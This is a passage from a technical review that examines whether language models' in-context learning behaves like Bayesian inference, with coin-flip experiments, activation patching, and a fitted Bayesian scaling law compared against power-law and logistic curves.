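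When γ is below 1, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds 1/(1 − γ) flips. This limit is 8.4 flips for Llama-3.1-8B (γ = 0.88) and 11.2 for the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the highest value. If a model discounted evidence about tasks at the same rate, its log odds would level off at κ/(1 − γ), where κ is the KL divergence per demonstration. In the film-review example, they would level off at 3.1 nats for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.1 for Mistral, which correspond to posteriors of 96 and 98 per cent. A 99 per cent posterior requires 4.6 nats, so on average neither model would reach it with any number of demonstrations.

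That inference may be too pessimistic, because the coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for changing coins would also discount old flips. A fit to sequences from an unchanging coin would be a fairer test of how models treat demonstrations of a fixed task. Gupta and colleagues add that instruction-tuned models generally discount more, but this holds for only two of the three pairs they report. The exception is Mistral, which discounted less after tuning, with γ rising from 0.69 to 0.91.

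Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used coins whose bias stayed fixed. They tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters and revealed 100 flips one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins more clearly, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1 while the Bayesian estimate stayed moderate. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for instance, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.745, and any prior with the weight of only a few flips gives nearly the same, so errors this late in the sequence are hard to explain by the choice of prior.

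These overshoots could have a different cause. The model was prompted to predict the next flip, and the best single guess for a coin that favours heads is always heads. A model tuned to give its best answer would predict heads more often than the coin lands heads, even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

In a second task, Samanta and colleagues described four types of film viewer by their average ratings, showed models up to 50 ratings from one viewer, and asked them to identify the viewer's type and predict the viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, which corresponds to a better posterior over tasks in the predictive equation, but their rating predictions did not improve reliably. Models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian reference, because it used the full distribution of ratings for each type and they were given only the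 averages.

Qwen2.5-7B seems to track the counts that a Bayesian predictor would use. For a sequence of coin flips, all that such a predictor needs is the number of heads and the total number of flips. Chlon and colleagues could read both almost perfectly from the model's activations. They then copied the part of the activations that encoded these counts from one prompt into another with different counts. This restored 85 to 88 per cent of the difference between the two prompts' outputs, whereas copying random parts restored none. The model therefore uses the counts, but so would a predictor that simply output the share of heads.

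Chlon and colleagues compared the models with that simpler predictor. With four symbols in the alphabet and four observations, Qwen2.5-7B's order-averaged prediction was closer to the Bayesian one by 0.76 bits. The simple predictor does badly there because it gives unseen symbols zero probability (raised to a small floor for the comparison). Adding one to each count removes nearly all of the difference, but that correction is what Bayesian inference with a uniform prior gives. For coin flips, then, sensible smoothing and Bayesian inference are the same thing, which limits what such experiments can show about whether models infer tasks.

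### A scaling law from Bayes' rule

Arora and colleagues took the opposite route and started from the curve. They derived a formula for the probability of the correct output after n demonstrations, which in its two-task form is

$$p_n = \frac{\rho_+\,P_+^{Kn+1} + \rho_-\,P_-^{Kn+1}}{\rho_+\,P_+^{Kn} + \rho_-\,P_-^{Kn}}.$$

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the true task and the alternative assign to the true task's examples, and ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the two tasks' priors. The efficiency K allows one demonstration to count as more or less than one Bayesian update, since demonstrations contain several tokens and vary in how informative they are.

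The derivation treats all demonstrations as identical, so K also reflects the noise between them. In the film-review example, where P₊ is 0.9 and P₋ is 0.5, the formula with K = 1 adds ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588 nats, per demonstration. Because some labels disagree with their reviews, the correct average is 0.368 nats, which the formula gives only if K is 0.63. A fitted K below 1 therefore does not by itself show that learning is inefficient.

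A little algebra turns the formula into

$$p_n = P_- + \frac{P_+ - P_-}{1 + \frac{\rho_-}{\rho_+}\,e^{-Kn\ln(P_+/P_-)}},$$

which is a logistic curve in n. It starts near P₋ if the true task is rare, rises, and approaches the plateau P₊ exponentially. With K = 1 and a prior of 0.001 in the film-review example, the posterior is still only 3 per cent after six demonstrations, passes one half at about twelve and reaches 99 per cent at about twenty.

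A good fit is weak evidence for the theory. When all its parameters are free, the rewritten formula can reproduce any rising logistic curve with a floor and a ceiling between 0 and 1, whatever process produced the data. Only the constraints between curves are specifically Bayesian. Arora and colleagues fitted several tasks at once with a single K, so the probabilities P₊ and P₋ must determine how fast a model learns each task.

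They compared the law with a power law, a bounded power law, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. On GINC, where all four fitted whole curves about equally well, their normalised errors were just under 0.03. For seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average errors were:

| Curve | Average normalised error |
|---|---|
| Logistic in ln n | 0.160 |
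| Bayesian | 0.163 |
| Bounded power law | 0.164 |
| Power law | 0.168 |

These averages combine two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks with several tests of other kinds, so they do not measure performance on capability tasks alone. The logistic curve's small lead over the Bayesian law was statistically significant, but most other differences were not. All four curves fitted much worse than they did on GINC. Many models also got worse near the end of their context window, so Arora and colleagues dropped the last tenth of each curve. None of the theories predicts such a decline when the task is fixed.

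Arora and colleagues conclude that real models behave in a way compatible with Bayesian inference, but they say they have not proved that the models perform it, because other curves fit equally well. A more demanding test is to change a quantity in the theory and check whether the matching fitted parameter changes too. They did this on GINC by fine-tuning networks on text from only one of the five tasks. The fitted prior of that task rose abruptly once there was enough fine-tuning data, as it should. But the fitted example probabilities of the other tasks also fell, so fine-tuning had changed more than the prior.

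### Measured curves and the exponential prediction

For a finite set of well-separated tasks, the theory predicts that the average error approaches its plateau exponentially. The measurements closest to a test are for symbol sequences, where Chlon and colleagues report the divergence of the order-averaged prediction from the Bayesian one, in bits:

| Observations | Two symbols, 7B | Two symbols, 14B | Four symbols, 7B | Four symbols, 14B |
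|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.116 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 256 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With four symbols, each fourfold increase in observations reduces the divergence by a factor of two to four, so the decline is close to a power law. An exponential curve through the first two values for the 7-billion-parameter model would give 0.002 at 64 observations, an eighth of the measured figure. The early values also understate the total error, because they cover only the probability on the permitted symbols. After four coin flips, Qwen2.5-7B put 9 per cent of its probability on other tokens, which adds at least 0.14 bits to the loss.

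The slow decline is consistent with the theory. The symbols' probabilities can take any value, so other tasks can be arbitrarily close to the true one, and even a Bayes-optimal predictor's excess loss falls only as 1/n. Moreover, the table measures the Bayes gap, and no theorem gives the rate at which that gap shrinks with the number of demonstrations at test time.

Benchmark averages cannot show whether models follow the theory either. Suppose errors fall exponentially on every task, at a rate of 0.5 per demonstration on half the tasks and 0.02 on the rest. The average error then falls by 59 per cent over the first ten demonstrations, but by less than a further 20 per cent over the next ten. The averaged curve looks much more like a power law than an exponential, although every task follows the theory exactly. Accuracy on a single task is more informative, but a few measurements are not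 enough. Qwen3-235B-A22B's improvement on distinctive national sports between two and eight demonstrations would fit any of the curves that Arora and colleagues compared.

A proper test would fix a small set of tasks, calculate the KL divergences between them, and predict the rate before measuring it. It would also need the model's token probabilities. Without access to these probabilities, Gupta and colleagues could not apply their method to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and they considered repeated sampling a costly and less reliable substitute.
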